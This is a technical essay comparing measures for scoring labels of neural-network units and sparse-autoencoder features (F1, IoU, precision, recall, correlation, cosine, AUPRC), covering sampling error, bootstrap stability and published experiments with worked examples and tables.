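The distortion is smaller in the detection task than the firing rates suggest, because firing rates are measured per token and the passages Llama saw while writing the labels were 256 tokens long. If a feature fires on each token independently with a probability of 0.1%, about 23% of such passages will contain at least one activation. With that share of active passages, the label with an F1 of 0.92 on a balanced sample would have an F1 of 0.87 on all passages. Activations tend to cluster, so the share is probably lower and the distortion larger. The correction should therefore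 use the share of active passages rather than the share of active tokens.

Random inactive passages also fail to expose the most revealing mistakes, as with the earlier label "the years 2000 and 2001". For one binary feature, a label about the verb "search" and its variants scored perfectly on both tasks. But when Quirke and colleagues read the passages closely, they found several uses of these words on which the feature was inactive. They suggest choosing inactive passages that resemble the active ones, which would expose these errors. Without weights, though, this sample would make precision look too low, because it would contain far more near misses than ordinary text.

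### Measuring precision and recall on separate samples

A researcher can estimate recall from a sample of the active set and precision from a sample of the concept set. These two values are enough to calculate F1 and IoU, so the researcher doesn't need to label thousands of inputs in the "neither" cell. However, a fair sample of the concept set is hard to get.

Huang and colleagues did essentially this with the labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Their mean precision of 0.64 and mean recall of 0.50 give an F1 of 0.56 and an IoU of 0.39, although every label had scored at least 0.8 with the method of Bills and colleagues. That score isn't directly comparable with F1 or IoU, because it measures how well predicted activations track real ones. Even so, a label that misses half of a neuron's activations is a much poorer description than readers would expect from a score of 0.8.

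The precision sample was a list of words and the recall sample came from ordinary text, so the combined F1 is not the F1 for any single dataset. Suppose a label covers 20 colour words and the neuron responds to the ten most common, which make up 95% of the colour words in ordinary text. Precision is 0.5 on the list and 0.95 on the text. With a recall of 0.8, F1 is 0.62 using the list precision and 0.87 using the text precision. Weighting each word in the list by its frequency in the text would remove this difference.

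For images, a generator can supply the sample of the concept set. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) feeds a unit's label to an image generator and compares the unit's activations on the results with its activations on ordinary control images, using AUC and the difference in mean activation. The same images could also be used to estimate precision. In the dog example, a researcher could generate 50 images of dogs and find that about 33 activate the unit, which gives a precision of about 0.67. Combining this with the recall of 0.80 from the 50 active photographs would give a rough F1 from 100 images.

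The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the generated dogs resemble real ones. Kopf and colleagues tested this on four ImageNet classifiers, with 50 classes each and 50 generated images per class. Generated images activated the output neuron for each class slightly more than real ones did, though the two sets of activations overlapped heavily. This suggests that precision estimated from generated images may be a little too high. Hidden units could react differently, since many respond to textures or backgrounds that a generator may not reproduce faithfully.

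The prompt also matters. Prompts asking for close-ups produced the most realistic images of ImageNet's objects, while a plain "photo of" worked better for scenes. A unit that detects large, centred dogs but misses small ones in the background would have high precision on close-ups and lower precision on holiday photographs.

Calculating F1 from the combined counts for the generated dogs and the control images would be a mistake, because the score would depend on how many images of each kind the researcher chose to include, as it does with balanced samples.

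### Datasets with complete labels

None of this is necessary when every input already has a correct label. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2023) uses sparse probing, which starts from texts with known labels, such as their language, and trains a classifier that can use only a few units. F1 then needs no more labelling than recall. But complete labels don't ensure a realistic mix of inputs. If someone builds a dataset in which half of the texts are in French, a unit's F1 for French on that dataset will be too high for text in which French is rare.

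The labels are also complete when researchers invent the concepts themselves. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features and trains sparse autoencoders with 4,096 features on them. Some known features are common, and others fire on about one input in two thousand. They can be correlated or arranged in hierarchies, like "golden retriever" under "dog". The program produces about 300,000 samples per second on one graphics processor, so half a minute yields thousands of examples of even the rarest feature.

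Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair each autoencoder feature with the known feature whose direction is most similar, then treat the autoencoder feature as a classifier for the known one. Their "precision" and "recall" are therefore swapped relative to the convention used here.

Matryoshka autoencoders had the highest mean F1, at about 0.88. Their features are arranged in nested groups that must each reconstruct the input on their own, so general concepts tend to go into the smallest group. Two widely used types, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, scored lower, with BatchTopK slightly ahead when many features were active at once. Matching pursuit autoencoders, which select features one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but had poor F1 scores. In a version with deeper hierarchies, the standard type did badly on both F1 and reconstruction.

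When the researchers raised the average number of active features per input from 15 to 45, precision rose and recall fell. This is expected, because each feature fires more often, so its active set includes more of the inputs that have the concept and also more of those that don't.

For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes with the correct labels and got a mean F1 of 0.974. They take the gap as evidence of a real weakness in current autoencoders. Noisy labelling can't explain the gap, because the labels contain no errors. The comparison favours the probes in two ways. They covered only the 4,096 most common features, and each probe used the threshold that gave it the highest F1, whereas an autoencoder feature counted as active whenever it was above zero. Pairing features by direction may also lower the autoencoders' scores somewhat, because the known feature with the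 most similar direction isn't always the one with the highest F1.

### How far chance can move the score

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove limits on the error that comes from using a finite dataset. They treat IoU as the share of correct answers among the inputs in A∪C, and apply a standard inequality for proportions. With probability at least 1 − δ,

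error in IoU ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

where m is the number of inputs in the union. The same limit holds for recall if m is the number of active inputs, and for precision if m is the number of inputs with the concept. The "neither" cell doesn't count, so a dataset can be enormous and still give a poor estimate.

In the dog example, m is 70 for IoU. The limit at 95% confidence is 0.16, so the true IoU could be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.73. F1 rises with IoU, so converting both ends gives a range of 0.58 to 0.85 for F1. The inequality is conservative, and the usual approximation for a proportion gives a limit of about 0.12. The union would need to contain about 740 photographs to bring the guaranteed limit down to 0.05.

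Yan and colleagues ran simulations with a unit that was active on 5% of inputs. They compared an ordinary concept, which also appeared in 5% of inputs, with a rare one, which appeared in 0.1%. The table shows the results of their formula for a dataset of 10,000 inputs.

| Concept | Measure | True value | Inputs that count | 95% limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Recall | 0.60 | 500 | 0.06 |
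| Ordinary | Precision | 0.60 | 500 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary | IoU | 0.43 | 700 | 0.05 |
| Rare | Recall | 0.02 | 500 | 0.06 |
| Rare | Precision | 0.90 | 10 | 0.43 |
| Rare | IoU | 0.02 | 501 | 0.06 |

Precision for the rare concept depends on only ten inputs. Yan and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,000 simulated datasets of each size. For the rare concept, precision and AUC had much larger errors than recall and IoU. Errors in all the measures shrank roughly with the square root of the dataset's size, so halving the error takes about four times as much data.

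The error in IoU is small here partly because the IoU is close to zero, so the small error does not show that IoU is reliable for rare concepts. The true IoU is 0.018, and the typical error in a dataset of 10,000 inputs is about 0.006, a third of the true value. That is accurate enough to reject the label but not to tell whether it is twice as good as another label with an IoU of 0.01.

The limits also assume that the inputs are independent draws. This is reasonable for separate photographs, but neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. A thousand dog pixels from one photograph provide much less evidence than a thousand photographs of dogs, so limits calculated from the pixel counts in Network Dissection would be far too tight.

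Huang and colleagues estimated precision from 20 words per neuron. For a neuron with a precision of 0.64, chance alone could easily move the result by 0.2 in either direction, so the score of any one neuron is only a rough guide. The average over 300 neurons is much steadier, so their finding about GPT-4's labels as a group is sound.

### Chance in the choice of label

The more concepts a search compares, the more likely it is that the winner scored highest partly by luck. To make the limit hold for all the candidates at once, Yan and colleagues divide δ by the number of candidates. For the 1,197 concepts in Broden, this makes the limit about 1.7 times as large. They also prove that the chosen concept's true score falls below the best true score among the candidates by at most twice this limit.

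To guarantee that the chosen concept's IoU is within 0.04 (Network Dissection's cut-off) of the best, a researcher would need about 13,500 independent inputs in each union. If the unit is active on 0.5% of inputs, getting an active set of that size requires a dataset of 2.7 million inputs. Few studies could meet this standard, though it is stricter than necessary because it ignores how much the concepts overlap.

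The bootstrap is a more practical check. The researcher repeatedly draws a new dataset of the same size from the original, with replacement, and chooses the unit's label again each time. Yan and colleagues did this 100 times for each unit with Network Dissection. The table shows averages over units in three image networks.

| Network | Resampled datasets in which the most frequent label won | Labels needed to cover 90% of the results |
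|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79% | 2.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91% | 1.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 28% | 7.0 |

For a typical unit in ConvNeXt-Base, the most frequent label was chosen in only about a quarter of the resampled datasets. Reporting a single label for such a unit would be misleading, so a short list would be better. Resampling doesn't require new annotations. For CLIP-Dissect, another labelling method, 100 repetitions added only about 30% to the running time, because the network processes each image only once.

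A label can stay the same across the resampled datasets and still be wrong, because those datasets all come from the same images. If every dog in the original stands on grass, every resampled dog does too. Yan and colleagues also derive a minimum probability that the short list contains the right concept, assuming that this concept is among the candidates and that its true score is higher than every other by a fixed margin. Their proof treats the repetitions as independent, but they are not, because they share the biases of one dataset. The short list is therefore better evidence of how much the choice of label varies than of whether the right label is on it.

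## Experiments that compare F1 and IoU with other measures

Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 measures on real units in two experiments. In the first, they damaged a correct label and checked whether the score fell. In the second, they took units with known concepts and checked whether the correct labels scored higher than wrong ones. F1 and IoU did well in both, but correlation did better, and in one network F1 and IoU did only slightly better than precision.

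### Removing half the labels and doubling them

The missing-labels test imitates a label that is too narrow. Each input with the concept loses its label with a probability of one half. The extra-labels test imitates a label that is too broad. Each input without the concept gains the label with probability

|C| / (n − |C|)

where n is the number of inputs, so the concept set doubles in size on average. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 1 and counted how many units had a score that fell by more than 0.001. The result for a measure is the share of units that pass this check. A fall of 0.002 counts as much as a fall of 0.5.

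The tests covered eight settings. A unit's correct concept is the class it predicts in the final layer of an image classifier, and the token it predicts in the final layer of a language model. Two settings use CUB200, a collection of bird photographs with labels for details such as wing colour. One uses a concept-bottleneck model, which has a layer trained so that each unit detects one concept from a fixed list. The other uses linear probes on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The table shows how often three measures fell when half the labels were missing.

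| Units | Number | Precision | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, ImageNet, final layer | 1,400 | 46.1% | 95.6% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, hidden layer | 2,048 | 47.3% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-18, Places365, final layer | 365 | 48.1% | 56.8% | 99.1% |
| ResNet-18, Places365, hidden layer | 512 | 45.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Concept-bottleneck model, CUB200 | 112 | 38.3% | 100% | 100% |
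| Linear probes on CLIP, CUB200 | 112 | 43.9% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2 small, final layer | 500 | 47.2% | 99.4% | 97.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, final layer | 500 | 49.5% | 97.9% | 98.7% |

The next table gives the averages over all eight settings for both tests. Cosine and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) are defined later.

| Measure | Fell with half the labels missing | Fell with the labels doubled |
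|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC, unit as truth | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| AUC, concept as truth | 52.8% | 100% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| Cosine | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Recall scores 0% on the second test because adding labels can never lower it. Precision's 45.7% on the first test reflects chance. Randomly removing labels leaves precision unchanged on average, so it rises for about half the units and falls for the rest. For simulated units that match their concept perfectly, precision stays at exactly 1 and therefore scores 0%.

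F1 and IoU always move in the same direction, so their results should be identical. The results differ by a fraction of a percentage point because F1 is almost double IoU when both are small, so F1 more easily falls by 0.001.

The two versions of AUC fail opposite tests, as the earlier example with spaniels and mammals suggests. Accuracy does badly on both tests because true negatives dominate it. Yan and colleagues compared five measures in simulations, and accuracy had the smallest sampling error for both ordinary and rare concepts. This is not a reason to prefer accuracy, because a score that hardly changes when half the labels are wrong will also hardly change from one sample to the next.

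The results for hidden layers are somewhat biased towards F1 and IoU. Hidden units have no known concept, so Oikarinen and colleagues treated the class or broader category with the highest IoU as correct for each unit. A label chosen this way probably has a high IoU partly by chance, so a random change to it is more likely to lower its IoU. Without the two hidden-layer settings, the average for F1 on the missing-labels test drops from 93.7% to 91.6%, while correlation stays above 99%.

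### Real subcategories in place of random ones

Real labelling mistakes are systematic rather than random. For example, someone might label a unit that responds to dogs "spaniel", which leaves out other breeds, or "mammal", which adds animals such as cats and horses. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on the vision transformer with categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. They replaced each broad category with its largest subcategory, and each single class with the smallest category that contains it.

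F1 fell for 91.8% of units with the narrower category, compared with 97.4% for random removal. With the broader category, it fell for 99.8%. Precision and recall also behaved much as they had with random changes. The paper calls the two sets of results "essentially identical", which is true of these three measures but not of all of them. With the unit as truth, AUC fell for 52% of units when the label was a real broader category, compared with 17% for random additions. Balanced accuracy fell for 65% of units, compared with 0%. A real category can be many times larger than the class it replaces, so even a measure that barely changes when labels are added may fall by more than 0.001.

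Changing the amount of damage to the labels made little difference to the results for F1 and IoU. When the researchers removed a quarter of the labels instead of half, F1 still fell for 92.8% of the vision transformer's units.

### The exception in a scene classifier

The obvious anomaly is the final layer of the ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. Removing half the labels lowered F1 and IoU for only 56.8% of its units.

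F1 and IoU pass under the paper's rule, which requires a measure's score to fall more than 90% of the time on average across the settings. They fail under the rule on the project page of Oikarinen and colleagues, which requires at least 90% in each setting. Only correlation and cosine pass under that second rule, since AUPRC fell for just 84.4% of the units in this layer.

A possible explanation is that the active sets were tiny. IoU is almost the same as precision when the active set is much smaller than the concept set, and precision is insensitive to missing labels. The recall results can be used to estimate how small the sets were. Recall stays the same only if every photograph in the overlap keeps its label, which has probability (1/2)^b for an overlap of b photographs. Recall did not fall for 4.3% of the units, which is between 1/32 and 1/16, so the typical overlap was probably four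 or five photographs.

This estimate applies to F1 only if F1 and recall used the same activation threshold. Oikarinen and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each measure, using 5% of the units. But if every scene class has the same number of photographs, and every unit is active on the same number of photographs, then recall, precision and F1 depend only on the overlap. They therefore rank all labels identically, so tuning should give them the same threshold. The second experiment supports this, because all three scored 0.964 on this layer.

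To see the effect of a tiny active set, suppose each class has 100 photographs and each unit is active on five photographs, of which four or five show the right scene. The table gives the approximate chance that each score falls by more than 0.001 when half the labels are removed.

| Measure | Overlap of four | Overlap of five | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 94% | 97% | 95.7% |
| IoU | 55% | 51% | 56.8% |
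| Precision | 45% | 49% | 48.1% |

The fit is close enough to make the explanation plausible, though the exact set sizes are a guess. The explanation is also consistent with results from the same network's hidden layer, where the threshold was fixed at the top 0.5% of activations and F1 fell for 99.8% of the units.

Random removal lowers IoU on average even when the active set is tiny, but only slightly. With an overlap of five, IoU would go from 0.050 to about 0.048, a drop that noise in a single random draw could easily hide. Oikarinen and colleagues mostly used one draw per unit. On the vision transformer they also tried averaging over several, and with three draws recall fell for 100% of units, up from 97%. Averaging would probably also raise the share for F1 and IoU on Places365, but it wouldn't make a drop of 0.002 any more useful to someone choosing a label.

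Tuning can select such a tight threshold because the few photographs that most activate a scene unit nearly all show the right scene, which is enough to separate the correct class from the others. When all the classes are the same size, there are no broader or narrower labels to rule out, and the tuning does not penalise a threshold that ignores 95% of the class.

### Units with known concepts

The second experiment uses units with known concepts to test whether a measure scores correct labels higher than wrong ones. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every unit with every concept on a list, giving a million pairs for a classifier with 1,000 classes. They then ranked all the pairs together by score and calculated the area under the precision-recall curve.

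For example, suppose there are two units. The first scores 0.9 with its correct label and 0.5 with a wrong one, and the second scores 0.4 with its correct label and 0.2 with a wrong one. Sorted from highest score to lowest, the pairs are correct, wrong, correct, wrong. At the first correct pair, all the pairs so far are correct. At the second, two out of three are. The area is the average of these shares, (1 + 0.67)/2, or 0.83. A perfect list, with all the correct pairs at the top, scores 1. Random scores give almost 0 for a classifier with 1,000 classes, because only one pair in a thousand is correct.

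In this example, both units would get the right label, but the result is below 1 because a wrong label for the first unit scored higher than the correct label for the second. The result therefore depends both on how well a measure chooses labels and on whether its scores are comparable across units. I'll call this result the ranking score to avoid confusion with AUPRC as a measure of labels.

| Measure | Average of all settings | ImageNet classes | ImageNet classes and broader categories | Concept-bottleneck units |
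|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.672 | 0.999 | 0.083 | 0.396 |
| Precision | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.859 | 0.680 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.814 | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.639 |
| AUC, unit as truth | 0.765 | 0.997 | 0.714 | 0.705 |
| AUC, concept as truth | 0.757 | 0.942 | 0.812 | 0.896 |
| AUPRC | 0.841 | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.671 |
| Cosine | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.904 | 0.899 |
| Correlation | 0.877 | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.888 |

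The paper's caption gives the number of settings as eight, but the averages match the ten settings in its detailed tables. Some settings use the dataset's own labels and others use labels predicted by SigLIP. For the linear probes on CUB200, the paper's list of settings gives the dataset as the source of the labels, but its results table gives SigLIP.

F1's average lead over precision is only 0.01. F1 beat both precision and recall in four of the ten settings, practically tied with them in two, and lost to at least one of them in the other four (to both for GPT-2 small).

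The ties occur because all the classes are equally large, as in Places365. An ordinary list of ImageNet classes contains no label that is too broad, so it can't show whether F1 is better than recall.

Oikarinen and colleagues dealt with this by adding 400 broader categories, with a unit for each. Recall's score dropped from 0.999 to 0.083, while the scores for F1 and IoU dropped only to 0.876. A unit for beagles has near-perfect recall for "beagle", but also for "dog", "mammal" and "animal", so many wrong pairs rank near the top. This is the clearest experimental evidence that recall gives high scores to labels that are too broad. With SigLIP's labels the difference was smaller, 0.576 for recall and 0.699 for F1, perhaps because SigLIP doesn't apply the broad categories to every image that belongs in them.

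Precision did well in the same test, scoring 0.859. Narrow labels hurt precision less than broad labels hurt recall, partly because most of the units represent single classes, which have no narrower label on the list.

### Why precision won on the bird concepts

On the concept-bottleneck units, precision scored 0.680 and F1 scored 0.639. The threshold is a likely cause of the gap, because it gives every unit the same number of active photographs, while the 112 concepts vary in frequency from about 5% of photographs upwards.

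Suppose the threshold makes each unit active on 20% of photographs, and one unit responds most strongly to a concept that appears in 5%. If the unit is active on all of that concept's photographs, precision (the share of the concept's photographs that are active) is 1, but recall (the share of active photographs that show the concept) is 0.25, so F1 is 0.4. A wrong label that covers half of all photographs and three-quarters of the active ones has a higher F1, 0.43, but a precision of 0.3. A loose threshold therefore lowers F1 for rare concepts without lowering precision.

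Chance may also have contributed. The researchers tuned each measure's threshold on five per cent of the 112 units, which is only five or six. A difference of 0.04 between two measures could easily come from which units they happened to use.

Cosine, correlation and AUC with the concept as truth, which all use the full range of activations, scored close to 0.9 here, while no measure that depends on a threshold for the unit exceeded 0.74. Turning the activations into yes or no is therefore a plausible reason for F1's low score. But using the full range doesn't guarantee a good result, since AUPRC with the concept as truth scored only 0.40, and Spearman correlation, which compares the rank order of the inputs on the two lists, scored 0.42.

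### Correlation, cosine and AUPRC

Correlation here means Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight-line relationship:

correlation = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(cᵢ − c̄)² )

For each input i, aᵢ is the unit's activation and cᵢ is the concept's value, which can be a yes or no or a probability. The bars denote averages over all inputs, and Σ means the sum over all inputs. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and needs no activation threshold. Cosine similarity is the same calculation without subtracting the averages:

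cosine = Σaᵢcᵢ / √( Σaᵢ² × Σcᵢ² )

If both lists contain only zeros and ones, Σaᵢcᵢ is the size of the overlap, and the two sums under the root are the sizes of the active set and the concept set. Cosine then equals |A∩C| / √(|A||C|), which is the geometric mean of precision and recall, √(PR).

For yes-or-no lists, correlation is the Matthews coefficient, which is close to √(PR) for rare units. With b, u, c and d again standing for "both", "unit only", "concept only" and "neither", dividing its numerator and denominator by d shows why:

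correlation = (b − uc/d) / √( (b + u)(b + c)(1 + u/d)(1 + c/d) )

As the number of true negatives grows, every term with d in the denominator shrinks to zero, leaving b / √((b + u)(b + c)), which is again √(PR). Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, proves this and includes a computer-checked proof. Ecologists had noticed it earlier. They didn't want a comparison of meadow flowers to depend on how many swamps were also surveyed, and the same reasoning supports ignoring true negatives when labelling units.

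In the example with 1,000 photographs, the correlation between the unit's active set and "dog" is 0.715, √(PR) is 0.730 and F1 is 0.727. So with yes-or-no data for a rare unit, correlation is nearly the same as F1 unless precision and recall are far apart.

AUPRC keeps the unit's active set fixed and moves a threshold along the concept values instead. At each threshold it calculates precision and recall, and it adds up precision multiplied by the gain in recall. If the concept values are only yes or no, there are just two steps. The first includes the inputs with the label, and the second includes everything, for which recall is 1 and precision is the firing rate α. This gives

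AUPRC = RP + (1 − R)α

For the dog unit, AUPRC is 0.80 × 0.67 + 0.20 × 0.05, or 0.54. When α is small, AUPRC is close to PR, the square of the geometric mean of precision and recall, so it ranks labels in almost the same order as cosine and correlation do on yes-or-no data.

### Where correlation's lead comes from

Correlation seems to do better because it uses the actual activations instead of reducing each one to a yes or no. Oikarinen and colleagues also think so, and add that a single threshold rarely suits every unit. The formulas above make it unlikely that the advantage comes from a better way of combining precision and recall.

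Their results allow a rough check, because AUPRC also needs a threshold for the unit and so, with yes-or-no concept labels, uses no more information than F1. In the six settings that clearly use the dataset's own labels, AUPRC's ranking score was on average 0.013 higher than F1's, while correlation's was 0.061 higher. Much of correlation's lead comes from the concept-bottleneck units, but it scored higher than F1 in all six settings.

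SigLIP's labels are probabilities, and AUPRC can use them without rounding. In the three ImageNet and Places365 settings with these labels, AUPRC beat F1 by an average of 0.055 and beat correlation in all three. So graded information seems to help whether it comes from the unit or from the concept labels. Researchers could test this directly by applying correlation to thresholded activations and checking whether its lead over F1 disappears.

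A hypothetical example shows what graded activations add. Of 1,000 photographs, 20 show spaniels and 30 show other dogs. A unit's activation is 1 on each spaniel, 0.1 on each of the other dogs and 0 on the remaining photographs.

| Measure | "Spaniel" | "Dog" |
|---|---|---|
| IoU, top 2% active | 1 | 0.4 |
| IoU, top 5% active | 0.4 | 1 |
| Correlation | 0.99 | 0.71 |

IoU is higher for whichever label better matches the inputs above the threshold. Correlation uses no threshold, and it is higher for "spaniel" because the neuron responds so weakly to other dogs. If that response were 0.5 instead of 0.1, correlation would be 0.94 for "dog" and 0.85 for "spaniel".

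One disadvantage of grading is that a few extreme activations can dominate the result. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 on all 60 dogs among 1,000 photographs, 20 on one photograph of a car, and 0 on the rest. If any activation above zero counts as active, IoU with "dog" is 60/61, or 0.98. Correlation is only 0.35, because the car contributes far more to the sum of squares than all the dogs together. Which score is more appropriate depends on whether the car's large activation matters for the researcher's purpose. Correlation is also harder to explain than IoU, since it isn't a share of any group of inputs.

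The advantage of correlation also depends on a representative sample. When Oikarinen and colleagues calculated it from 25 top-activating and 25 random inputs, its average ranking score dropped from 0.877 to 0.661, below F1's 0.814 on the full data.

### Cosine's failure when a constant is added

Cosine passes both label tests and came second in the ranking experiment, but it has a serious fault. It can change completely when every activation of a unit rises by the same amount, even though the unit still responds to the same things and the next layer can cancel the change by adjusting its constants. Correlation stays the same because it subtracts the average, and F1 and IoU stay the same because the order of the activations does not change.

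Adding 1 to every activation of the yes-or-no dog unit makes it output 2 on the 50 photographs where it was active and 1 on the other 950. Its cosine with "dog" falls from 0.73 to 0.38, and its cosine with the label "anything" rises from 0.22 to 0.98. With a large enough constant, the activations become nearly equal and the cosine with each concept approaches the square root of that concept's frequency, so the most common concept always scores highest, whatever the unit responds to.

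Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to the activations of the concept-bottleneck units. In their table, cosine's ranking score fell from 0.899 to 0.044, and no other measure's score changed. The paper's text gives different figures for the same drop, 99.07% to 0.93%, but both versions show a collapse.

This illustrates a limit they acknowledge, that passing the label tests is necessary for a reliable measure but not sufficient. The tests compare a label with damaged versions of itself on the same unit, so they can't reveal faults that appear when the unit's average activation changes or when a completely different concept competes with the right one.

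### Other pairs of one-sided measures

If F1 works because its two components detect opposite errors, the harmonic mean of other such pairs should work too. Oikarinen and colleagues tested several pairs in simulations. The two versions of AUC each failed one of the two label tests, but their harmonic mean passed both, as did the harmonic mean of the two versions of balanced accuracy. The harmonic mean of recall and the version of AUC that treats the unit as truth still failed the extra-labels test, because both components stay high when a label is too broad.

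On the ImageNet units with broader categories, the combined balanced accuracy had a ranking score of 0.889 with true labels and 0.704 with SigLIP's labels, slightly above F1's 0.876 and 0.699. The combination of recall and AUC, with the concept as truth, was less dependable, scoring 0.889 with true labels but only 0.008 with SigLIP's. The researchers tried the combinations in only a few settings and call for a more thorough study before anyone relies on them.

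### From known units to hidden ones

Training pushes a classifier's final units to match their classes and concept-bottleneck units to match their concepts. Hidden units aren't trained to match particular concepts, and they may respond to several things or to patterns with no name. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that the measures could rank differently on hidden units, so the ranking should not be relied on too heavily. They are more confident about the label tests, because the formulas show that the failures come from rare concepts rather than from a particular network.

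Testing on units with known labels may make F1 and IoU look better than they would on hidden units. The experiment chose each threshold using other units in the same layer whose labels were known, and a researcher studying hidden units doesn't have such labels. A poor threshold would lower F1 and IoU but wouldn't affect correlation. On the other hand, hidden units may have more stray extreme activations than a classifier's final units, whose outputs are limited to between 0 and 1. Those activations would hurt correlation more than they would hurt F1 and IoU.

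Later work has moved towards correlation but still uses one-sided measures. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026) uses correlation in a crowd-sourced study with 180 inputs per unit and three raters per input, costing about $2.20 per unit-label pair. The expected error in the correlation is about 20% when SigLIP supplies the prior probabilities and 25% when every input has the same prior. Differences between good measures may therefore matter less in practice than errors in the labels.

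*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), which proposes a way to label units in image models, reports three scores. Two of them use images generated from the label: the unit's average activation on these images, and the AUC for distinguishing them from random images. These two scores can both be high when the label is too narrow. For example, a dog unit labelled "spaniel" would respond strongly to generated spaniels. The third score is the correlation between the unit's activations and SigLIP's estimates on real photographs, which falls if the label leaves out many of the inputs that activate the unit.
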